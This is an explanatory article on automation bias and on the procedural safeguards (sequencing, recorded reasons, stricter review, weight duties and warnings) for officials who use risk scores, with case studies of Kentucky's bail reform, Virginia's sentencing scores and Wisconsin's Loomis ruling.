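# Procedural safeguards against automation bias in decisions that use AI risk scores

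## Automation bias, risk scores and the three safeguards

A risk score is a number or category, computed from recorded facts about a person or case, that estimates the chance of a future or hidden event, such as a defendant missing a court date or a scan containing a cancer. Judges, caseworkers, prison staff, immigration officers and doctors often see such a score when they make decisions. Some scores are wrong, and the law usually leaves the decision to a person in the hope that they will notice the error. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when available evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

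Procedural rules are one possible protection against automation bias. An agency can require officials to form a judgment before they see the score, write down their reasons, or face closer review by someone else. It can also take lighter measures, such as instructing officials to give the score significant weight or printing a warning about its accuracy. How much any of these measures changes what people do with a wrong score is an empirical question.

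### From recorded facts to a recommendation

US courts use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. It is a useful example of how a risk score is produced because its whole calculation is public. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a short guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which supports courts in using the tool, lists nine facts about age, current charges and record. Each fact carries points, and separate totals estimate the chance of a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new violent arrest.

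For example, a 22-year-old might have another charge pending, one earlier misdemeanour conviction and one missed hearing in the past two years. For the chance of missing court, the pending charge adds 1 point, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 2. A conversion table turns these 4 points into a score of 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the chance of a new arrest, age adds 2 points, the pending charge 3, the conviction 1 and the missed hearing 1. These 7 points convert to a score of 5. At 23, the same person would have 5 points and a score of 4, because age would no longer add points.

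The PSA does not use machine learning. Its points appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, rounded to whole numbers, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts. Most deployed criminal justice tools are of this older kind. The only working exception Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could find was a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, at the Pennsylvania parole board.

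Any such score is based on a probability, and somebody has to decide whether, say, a 35% chance of reoffending counts as "high risk". A lower cut-off flags more people who would not reoffend, while a higher one misses more who would. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this as a normative choice, since data cannot show which mistake is worse.

A recommendation goes further than a score by naming an action, such as release or detention, and somebody has to decide which scores lead to which action. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that each pretrial system using the PSA must first write its own "Release Conditions Matrix", a policy that matches scores to conditions of release. Two counties can therefore attach different conditions to the same score, and a judge can accept that a defendant's risk is high but reject the matrix's recommendation.

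These tools make many mistakes. Researchers often measure their accuracy by the "area under the curve", the chance that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend as riskier than a randomly chosen person who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Six US pretrial tools, including the PSA, scored from 0.64 to 0.73 in a systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite.

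### Why a person decides

A risk score reflects only recorded facts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of things a judge can see in court but the calculation leaves out. The decision also usually depends on more than risk. A sentencing judge weighs deterrence and what the offence deserves, and a forecast of reoffending has no bearing on the latter.

Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024), in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, a guide for public bodies, think that uncritical reliance on a score probably also breaches principles of British administrative law. When a statute gives a power to a minister, the minister or the department's own staff must normally exercise it, so letting an outside company's software settle the matter may amount to improper delegation. An official who applies a policy without thinking about the case at hand unlawfully "fetters"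 their discretion.

A safeguard that protects human judgment is worth having only where that judgment improves the decision. In a study of 62 judges that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, some judges beat the algorithm, apparently because they found useful information in the case file. Judges who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, a fact that predicted little. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, cites work showing that people tend to blend their own estimate with an algorithm's, so they rely on the algorithm too much when their own estimate is better and too little when it is worse. Zerilli and colleagues recommend that organisations bar people from interfering with any part of a task that a system clearly does better.

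### Four ways to misuse a score

*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on health care, defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes a fuller definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

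Automation bias causes errors of commission and errors of omission. A judge makes an error of commission by detaining a defendant because of a high risk score, even though a letter in the file shows that the score is based on hearings missed by another man with the same name. A caseworker makes an error of omission by closing a report because the screening tool raised no flag, even though the notes describe a child's unexplained burns.

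Anchoring is the influence of a previously seen number on a later judgment. For example, an immigration officer who would have put the risk of absconding at 30% sees a score of 70%, settles on 40% after some thought, and believes this estimate is independent. Even an irrelevant number can have this effect, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) notes, citing Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 experiments. Some researchers classify anchoring on a computer's output as a form of automation bias, but the two are worth distinguishing because an official can reject a score and still shift their own estimate towards it.

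Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have watched the algorithm do better overall. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as a civilian airliner.

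Selective adherence means following a score when it fits what the official already believes and dismissing it when it doesn't. A school official might accept a prediction of poor performance for a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority, but dismiss the same prediction for another teacher. Averages can hide this, since the official's overall rate of following the tool may look normal. *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a mock predictive policing system, points to a milder form of the same habit. Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. This is reassuring when a recommendation is bad and an experienced officer would doubt it, but less so when the officer's intuition is wrong.

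### How common automation bias is

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Its size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is. The report's main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer. The report lists several remedies that researchers have proposed, including accountability for decisions, slow and deliberate thinking, accurate expectations of the system, and "reliance drills", which periodically test whether staff rely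 on the system too much. It adds that such measures depend heavily on context.

Their subject is general-purpose AI, which is very different from a points-based risk score used in court. Other reviews also suggest caution in applying the result to such scores. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as guessing whether a stranger would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts doing a task from their own field. A few studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find the bias, but it was much weaker.

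Zerilli and colleagues conclude from the older literature that automation bias afflicts experts as much as novices, even after rigorous training. Two recent experiments suggest otherwise, though neither is large or decisive. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 on a target identification task and compared them with 702 members of the public. Everyone answered once alone, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and again two weeks later with a deep-learning system's estimate available. Those with more experience relied on the system less. However, in about 7% of the assisted estimates, a pathologist who had been right alone switched to the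 system's wrong answer.

The quality of the tool may matter as much as the expertise of the user. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. A pretrial score with an area under the curve of 0.7 is not consistently very accurate, and a judge who has used one for a year has probably seen it fail. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges often override risk assessments and that the field evidence does not suggest over-reliance.

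### Why agreement does not measure bias

Part of the difficulty with the field evidence is that researchers can most easily count the agreement rate, the share of all cases in which the person's decision matches the output. Automation bias concerns the over-reliance rate, the share of cases with a wrong output in which the person followed it. The two rates can differ greatly.

Suppose a score is right in 70 of 100 cases. Official A follows all 70 right scores and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Official B follows 63 of the right scores and 27 of the wrong ones.

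| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Right scores followed (of 70) | 70 | 63 |
| Wrong scores followed (of 30) | 20 | 27 |
| Agreement rate | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance rate | 67% | 90% |
| Correct decisions, if the choice is yes or no | 80 | 66 |

Both officials agree with the score 90% of the time and override it ten times. All ten of Official A's overrides correct a mistake. Official B overrides a tenth of the right scores and a tenth of the wrong ones, as if choosing at random, and makes fewer correct decisions than the 70 the office would have made by always following the score. Official B also shows that a person can follow too many wrong scores and reject too many right ones in the same week.

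In general, the agreement rate equals the score's accuracy times the share of right outputs followed, plus the score's error rate times the over-reliance rate. For Official A that is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.67, or 0.9. Even when the score's accuracy is known, the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the over-reliance rate, because the share of right outputs followed is also unknown. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges in the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time. If the recommendations had been right in 70 of every 100 cases, the judges could have followed all 70 right ones and none of the wrong ones, an over-reliance rate of zero, or 40 right ones and all 30 wrong ones, a rate of 100%. The trial also compared error rates with and without the score and found no significant difference, which is better evidence than the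 70% agreement rate.

To measure the over-reliance rate, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong, and in criminal justice they often cannot. For example, nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. Experiments get round this by using cases whose answers are already known, which makes them somewhat less realistic. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in selective college admissions, tests only whether different scores lead to different decisions on the same applicant, not which decisions are right. This isolates the score's influence, but that influence is harmful only when the score is worse than the judgment it displaces.

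Rates of automation bias also depend on the denominator. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report is a share of all assisted estimates, whether the AI output was right or wrong. Official B's 90% over-reliance rate is a share of wrong outputs only. As a share of all cases, the same 27 mistaken agreements would be at most 27%.

### Weight duties

Legislatures usually tell officials how seriously to take a score by using a phrase about weight. These weight duties range from permission to something close to a command. Courts do not interpret the phrases uniformly, but their ordinary meanings are roughly as follows.

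| Weight duty | What the official must do with the score | What it takes to decide otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| "May consider" | Nothing; the official may leave it unread | No explanation |
| "Must consider" | Read it and take it into account | Any genuine reason, once the official has considered the score |
| "Significant weight" | Treat it as a major factor | Other factors strong enough to outweigh it |
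| "Prima facie evidence" | Accept it as enough, by itself, to support a finding | Evidence on the other side |
| Presumption | Reach the set outcome | Rebuttal, usually by the party who loses under the presumption |

A judge under a "must consider" rule can read the score, give it almost no weight and stay within the law. New Jersey has called recommendations against pretrial release "prima facie evidence", a standard that shifts the burden to whoever wants the other result. A presumption goes further because, unless someone rebuts it, the decision-maker must reach the prescribed outcome.

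None of these phrases comes with a number, so two judges can obey the same one and weigh the score very differently. A more basic weakness is that the weight duty applies to right and wrong scores alike. A heavier duty should raise the agreement rate, but it doesn't help the official tell right scores from wrong ones, so Official B could comply with every line of the table.

### The three safeguards

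A sequencing requirement obliges the official to form a judgment, and usually to record it, before seeing the automated output. Its main purpose is to keep the output from anchoring the official's first estimate. It should also reduce errors of omission, because the official must look through the file without knowing what the system flagged. Psychologists call devices like this cognitive forcing. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI systems that use software tools, notes in its survey of the human research that asking people to decide first reduces over-reliance. People may resent the requirement, since Zerilli and colleagues warn that users tend to like a system less the more it forces their attention. Sequencing also does not prevent an official from recording a careful estimate of 30%, seeing the score, and then abandoning the estimate without further thought.

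Recorded reasons are a written explanation of the decision. Requiring them is meant to make officials look for evidence and notice when the score is the only evidence they have. A two-sided rule requires reasons in every case, while a one-sided rule requires them only when the official departs from the output, which makes agreement quicker. In the labelling experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, participants let more errors stand when correcting them took extra work. This suggests that a one-sided rule, though it looks like a check on carelessness, could plausibly increase over-reliance.

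Under stricter review, a second decision-maker examines the first decision more closely. Under a deferential standard, the reviewer steps in only for a serious mistake, while under *de novo* review the reviewer decides the matter afresh. Review can catch errors after the fact, but it may also prevent them, because an official who expects somebody to check the reasoning has cause to be careful. This idea goes back to early flight-simulator studies, and Zerilli and colleagues report that accountability does seem to counteract some of the effects of automation bias. But if reviewers check only decisions that override the score, officials are safer following it. A reviewer who reads the score before examining the case may also anchor on it.

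In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants and found that explaining the output was often not enough to reduce automation bias or improve accuracy. Overly technical explanations, and even simplistic ones, can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced staff. Making an effort to verify the output did help, and each of the three safeguards is meant to get people to make that effort.

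### How a score can count twice

Weight duties and sequencing interact in a way that is easiest to see with numbers. The following is an illustration with invented figures.

Suppose an official estimates a defendant's risk at 30%, the risk score is 70%, and a statute sets the score's weight at 0.4. No real statute is this precise, but under this one the official should arrive at 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 70% = 46%.

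If the official instead sees the 70% score first, anchoring moves the official's own estimate a quarter of the way towards it, from 30% to 40%. The official then applies the legal weight in good faith and gets 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70% = 52%. If the office detains people above 50%, the defendant goes to jail because the official saw the score first.

A standard measure called the weight of advice gives the score's true influence. It divides the distance the person moved by the distance between the person's first estimate and the advice:

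weight of advice = (final judgment − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The score's true weight here is (52 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30), or 0.55, instead of the legal weight of 0.4. The score counts twice because it also influences the estimate that was supposed to balance it. With a legal weight *w* and an anchoring pull *a*, the true weight is *w* + (1 − *w*) × *a*. If an order to disregard the score sets *w* to zero, the official still ends up at 40%.

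It is hard to say how large the pull is in practice. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk moved about 54% of the way. In their own experiment, the system's estimate had nearly as much influence on the final answer as the pathologist's earlier one, and more under time pressure. These figures combine anchoring with deliberate and possibly sensible use of the advice; if the advice is independent and well meant, going halfway can be rational. The formula also requires an estimate made before seeing the advice. An official who saw the score at the outset never made one, and a judge reviewing the 52% cannot discover that it should have been 46%.

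## Kentucky bail: a required score and a recommendation

In Kentucky, researchers can estimate the effect of a recommendation separately from that of a risk score. Judges there were already hearing risk scores in June 2011, when a new law added a recommended decision for low and moderate scores without changing how scores were calculated. Courts often adopt a score and a recommendation at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one changed judges' decisions.

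### The score and the phone call

From 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, the state used the same version of the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions for predicting whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial. Kentucky's pretrial services agency built it by fitting a regression model to the state's records. Like the PSA, which replaced it in July 2013, it was a points-based tool and not machine learning. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) lists the points for each answer.

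| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| No verified local address for the past 12 months | 2 |
| Active warrant for a missed hearing, or an earlier missed hearing in a felony or misdemeanour case | 2 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
| No verified means of support | 1 |
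| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| Earlier missed hearing in a criminal traffic case | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A defendant arrested while another case was pending, with one missed hearing, one misdemeanour conviction and a history of drug abuse, would score 13, the top of the moderate band. If the pretrial officer also could not verify a job or other means of support, the defendant would score 14 and be classed as high risk.

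Within 24 hours of booking, the officer interviewed the defendant, added up the points and telephoned a judge, who decided in a few minutes without seeing the defendant. The judge heard the risk level but not the number, so scores of 6 and 13 were reported the same way. Albright listened to eight sample calls that were on the agency's website in 2019. The calls covered the defendant's name and age, the risk level, the charges and the police account of the incident. No rule required the officer to present this information in a particular order.

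### What the law required

The reform was part of House Bill 463, a large criminal justice bill responding to a decade of growth in the number of incarcerated people. According to the Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 463* record, the Senate passed it 38–0 and the House approved the final version 96–1. It took effect on 8 June 2011.

Under the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011), a judge had to consider whether the defendant was a flight risk, unlikely to appear for trial or likely to endanger the public. If the risk was low, the judge "shall order" release on the defendant's own recognizance (a promise to return) or on an unsecured bond (payable only if the defendant fails to return). The same default applied to moderate-risk defendants, but the judge also had to consider conditions such as GPS monitoring or drug testing. The law set no default for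 high-risk defendants.

That section did not mention the risk assessment. Its default depended on the judge's own view of the risk, so a judge who heard "moderate" on the phone could decide that the defendant was a high risk and set money bail. Lawyers nonetheless thought from the start that courts had to use the tool, and Preston (2011) told the state's public defenders so in a commentary, *Pretrial Release and HB463*. The bill defined "pretrial risk assessment" elsewhere and required the state Supreme Court to write guidelines for defendants whom the tool rated moderate or high. In July 2012, an amendment added an explicit duty to consider the assessment to *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, in the Kentucky Revised Statutes. The same wording was still there in January 2025. The weight duty is a plain "must consider", and the outcome is mandatory once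 the judge finds the risk low or moderate.

Judges could easily depart from the default. Defendants in jail earned $100 a day towards their bail, and the 2011 section required a judge to give reasons in a written order only when refusing release despite this credit because of flight risk or danger. A companion section, the Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense for which conviction may result* (2011), was stricter about certain drug charges. It required the judge to release the defendant without money bail unless the judge found a flight risk or a danger and gave the reasons in writing. In ordinary cases, Albright reports, a judge could override the recommendation by saying a few words to the pretrial officer, such as "flight risk". This was a one-sided reasons rule, but a much lighter one than New Jersey's later requirement of written reasons.

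On Preston's reading, the bill let judges set money bail only for high-risk defendants, but its new caps on bail and its daily credit excluded anyone found to be a flight risk or a danger, so the caps and credit would help almost nobody. He still expected pretrial detention to fall significantly if judges applied the law as written. He doubted that all of them would, so he urged defence lawyers to appeal "often and early".

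### A large change in bail and a small one in release

The legislature was asking for a big change. In the months before the reform, 90% of cases had low or moderate scores, but judges released only 32% of defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a recommendation that matched existing practice would have covered only scores below 4. The actual cut-off of 14 was a policy decision about how many people should have to pay.

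The share of low- and moderate-risk cases in which judges released the defendant without money bail rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, to about half. Judges therefore still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the recommendation was against it. High-risk cases showed no similar rise in release without money bail.

Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the first study of the reform, used records of more than a million criminal cases to track the reform's effects. Bail practice changed significantly, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Money bail does not always mean jail. A defendant who would have paid a few hundred dollars and gone home could now go home without paying, which changed the bail statistics but not the release rate. Both changes faded as judges gradually returned to their old habits. The extra releases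 also came with more missed hearings and pretrial crime.

Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after accounting for regional differences in trends. Critics had feared that risk scores would widen those disparities. The regional adjustment matters because Black and white defendants in Kentucky tend to live in different counties. If judges in mostly white counties relax bail more than judges elsewhere, the statewide gap grows even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike.

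In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac concluded that Kentucky's reform had little or no effect on incarceration, even though the tool clearly favored release for a large share of defendants. They also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tool. On this evidence, excessive deference by judges was not Kentucky's main problem.

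### Separating the recommendation from the score

Stevenson measured the effect of the whole reform. To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from the period when the points stayed fixed. Albright also excluded many minor offences because, under the bill, police also had to issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which could have changed the mix of defendants.

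The first comparison sets low- and moderate-risk cases, which gained a recommendation in June 2011, against high-risk cases, which did not. If both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the extra change in the first group is the effect of the reform. Lenient decisions (release without money bail) rose by about 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, an increase of roughly half. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

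A second comparison uses only cases near the cut-off. A defendant with 13 points is barely less risky than one with 14, but after the reform only the defendant with 13 came with a recommendation. Comparing the two directly would still be misleading, because the defendant with 13 was also labelled "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cut-off were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the reform, so Albright measured the gap in lenient decisions at the cut-off before and after June 2011 and subtracted one from the other.

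| Gap in lenient decisions at the cut-off | Before the reform | After the reform | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate and high (13 against 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |
| Low and moderate (5 against 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |

Judges released 16% of defendants with 14 points without money bail, so an increase of 6.2 points is a rise of about 40%.

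The estimate of 6.2 points could still be too high. Before the reform, officers did not have to mention the risk level on the phone. If some judges began hearing it only in June 2011, part of the 6.2 points is the effect of the label. The label's own effect can be seen in the second row of the table, at the boundary between low and moderate, because defendants on both sides got the same recommendation. Its effect before the reform was 80% of its effect afterwards (7.9 ÷ 9.9). Albright infers that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases.

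If the label caused the whole 6.5-point gap before the reform, and judges used it in 80% of cases, its full effect would be 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or 8.1 points. Extending the label to the other 20% of decisions could then account for at most 0.2 × 8.1, or 1.6 points. That leaves between 4.6 and 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of 30 to 40%.

Earlier drafts put the effect higher, at 50% for marginal cases in Albright's March 2024 draft and 40% in another version of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The current range is more careful and allows for judges who had not been using the levels, but it is still less exact than it looks. It does not account for chance variation in the underlying estimates, and fewer than three months of data came from before the reform. The 2.0-point difference in the table, on which the 80% depends, was not statistically significant. The effect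 is also modest in absolute terms, at about five or six more lenient decisions per hundred marginal cases.

Albright also ran a check that does not rely on these calculations, looking at people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Any judge could see that they were low risk, so the label should have added almost no information. Before the reform, judges released 66% of them without money bail, and afterwards that share rose by about 15 percentage points. This is strong evidence that something other than new information about risk changed judges' decisions.

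Recommendations can also push towards detention. Albright cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. But the agency changed the scores at the same time, so the Kentucky evidence better isolates the effect of recommendations.

### Blame and anchoring

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation makes a visible mistake less damaging to the judge's reputation. Judges who care about their reputation have a reason to be harsh, because people can see who released a defendant who then commits a crime, but they can't tell when a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released.

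In Albright's model, the judge sets money bail when

chance of detention × cost of detaining < chance of misconduct × cost of being blamed

The left side is the judge's expected loss from demanding money, which leads to detention only if the defendant cannot pay. The right side is the expected loss from leniency. To use invented numbers, suppose the defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct and the blame would be a loss of 10 units to the judge, so leniency has an expected loss of 2. Money bail has a 50% chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which would be a loss of 3 units, so its expected loss is 1.5 and the judge demands money. If the legislature then recommends release and the loss from blame falls from 10 to 7, the expected loss from leniency falls to 1.4. The judge releases the defendant, still believing that the risk is 20%.

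In an interview with McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, Albright says that after the reform "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

Simple anchoring on the score explains the results much less well. In most cases, judges were already hearing the same levels before June 2011, so any influence the levels had on their estimates was already present. It is particularly hard to see how anchoring would change the treatment of a first-time misdemeanour defendant whom the judge already thought harmless.

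The recommendation could itself have been an anchor, though. A judge who starts from "release without money" and looks for reasons to change it may decide differently from a judge who starts with no default. Convenience could matter too, since judges could accept the recommendation without explanation. More basically, judges may have been obeying the law. Albright calls the default a recommendation, but the statute said that courts "shall order" release, and some judges presumably took that literally. Like the blame model, each of these explanations predicts more leniency below the cut-off and no change above it. Albright does not separate them, and claims only that the results are consistent with the blame explanation.

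Evidence from elsewhere makes blame a more plausible explanation. If judges defer to avoid blame, they should defer more when the public is watching, whereas there is no obvious reason for anchoring to get stronger before an election. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of competitive partisan elections, found that judges seeking re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct barely changed. This fits the blame explanation but doesn't prove it, because a nervous judge might jail more high-risk defendants before an election even without an algorithm, which would look like deference in the data.

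The Kentucky judge Julie Reinhardt Ward defended judges' discretion in testimony on a later bill to restrict money bail, saying that judges "have obligations to our voters and the community", according to The Advocate-Messenger's *Judges*. Albright also mentions a district attorney in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail committed a killing. Critics argued in part that the bail was inconsistent with the man's risk assessment.

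A sequencing requirement guards against anchoring, but a judge who fears blame can still follow the recommendation for self-protection. Requiring reasons only for departures from the recommendation could make this worse by giving critics a document to quote. Review would help only if it also exposed judges to criticism for following a bad recommendation.

Albright measured a change in how often judges agreed with the recommendation, not over-reliance, so the findings don't establish that Kentucky's judges were wrong to follow it. For evidence on mistaken recommendations, Albright cites research on sentencing guidelines by Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl. They studied cases where officials had made calculation errors and found that recommendations set too high or too low by mistake affected sentences, which is much closer to automation bias.

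### Virginia's sentencing scores

Virginia used a points-based risk score when sentencing people convicted of felonies, partly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac's brief for the American Constitution Society describes the same disappointing results as in Kentucky, with little or no effect on overall incarceration and large differences between judges.

Their fuller study, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter sentences to those with lower scores, so total sentence length hardly changed. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, making this a second case in which early influence faded.

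Age explains part of what happened. Young people reoffend more, so youth raised the risk score. But judges have long been lenient with young offenders because they consider them less culpable, and they continued to be. Many of these overrides would count as errors if the only goal were preventing crime, but at sentencing they may reflect a goal that the score leaves out.

### Are judges right when they override?

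Bail is a better test of override quality because the law gives judges a narrower job. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studies a setting in which judges had to release most defendants while minimizing missed hearings and new arrests, and could not pursue other goals. The researchers developed a method for comparing judges with an algorithm even though nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released.

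They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of them made overrides no better than random. These judges resemble Official B in the earlier example, and a safeguard that only encouraged them to override more often would do harm.

Recent news may be one reason for poor overrides. Albright reports that Angelova and colleagues, in a 2023 version of their study, found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest provides no information about the next defendant's risk. It could make judges overestimate that risk, or it could make them more afraid of blame, as in Albright's model.

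About a tenth of judges, however, did at least as well as the algorithm when they overrode it, so restricting everyone's discretion would prevent some good decisions along with a larger number of bad ones. Averages can hide this variation, just as Kentucky's statewide figures hide the difference between judges who followed the tool closely and those who mostly ignored it. A court system would need to know how good each judge's overrides are before adopting a rule to encourage or discourage them.

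## Wisconsin: written warnings and a randomised trial

Whereas Kentucky's legislature gave risk scores more influence over bail by attaching a recommendation to them, the Wisconsin Supreme Court tried to limit their influence at sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), it ruled that judges may consider a risk score only for certain purposes and that the report containing it must carry a written warning.

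A warning is the weakest kind of safeguard because it informs the judge without requiring them to make an estimate first, write anything down or face a reviewer. It is also cheap, which makes it attractive to courts. Researchers have tested Wisconsin's version. Dane County, Wisconsin, later hosted the first randomised field trial of a risk score in court, which tested whether seeing a score changes decisions.

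### The case against Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse County said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The other three were dismissed but "read in", which meant the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

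The judge also received a presentence report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that Northpointe designed for corrections departments. COMPAS uses the defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from 1 to 10, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. Loomis scored high on all three. Northpointe keeps the calculation secret, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that attempts to reconstruct it suggest it is close to a linear regression, which adds up weighted facts. COMPAS is therefore probably much more like the PSA than like modern machine learning.

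The presentence report already warned against using risk scores to set the length of a sentence or to choose between prison and probation. The prosecutor nonetheless told the judge that the high scores were factors in choosing the right sentence. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

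### Why the court allowed the score

Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process in three ways: he could not check a secret calculation, a score drawn from group data denied him an individual sentence, and COMPAS took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court answered the secrecy objection by saying that Loomis could check the facts that went into the score, though not their weights. His report listed 21 questions and answers, which recorded 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could also argue that the scores were wrong. This right of challenge is limited, because a defendant who finds a mistaken arrest in the list can point it out but cannot show how much it raised the score, as he could with the PSA, whose scores anyone can recalculate.

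The court accepted that COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. A sentence based on the score alone might therefore be unlawful, but a judge could consider the score alongside other evidence. The court expected judges to use their discretion, and cited corrections department guidance that staff should disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

Men reoffend more often than women on average, so the court reasoned that a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both. Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex, and he had not brought a claim under the Constitution's equal protection clause.

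The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge said at a later hearing that it "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. That statement is weak evidence that the scores had no influence. A judge who has seen three high scores cannot go back and decide without them, and people influenced by an anchor often believe their judgment is their own.

The judge also described the score as reinforcing what Loomis's record suggested. But COMPAS draws largely on criminal history, so the score and the record were not independent, and the 12 arrests could count against Loomis both directly and through the score.

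### The limits and the five cautions

The court approved three uses of COMPAS: diverting low-risk offenders from prison, assessing whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and setting the conditions of supervision. Judges may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether community supervision would be safe. These rules are hard to apply together, because a judge who finds community supervision unsafe will usually choose prison.

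Judges must also explain which factors other than COMPAS independently support the sentence, so the ruling requires recorded reasons as well as a warning. However, judges have to justify only the sentence, not how they used the score. A judge who gave the score great weight could comply by citing the offence and the defendant's record.

The written warning must list the limits on using the score and inform the judge of five cautions:

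- Northpointe has not disclosed how COMPAS weighs facts or calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools also need regular checks as populations change.
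- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected these cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but none includes a number. A judge who reads that scores may be too high for minority defendants does not learn by how much, or whether the score in this case is wrong.

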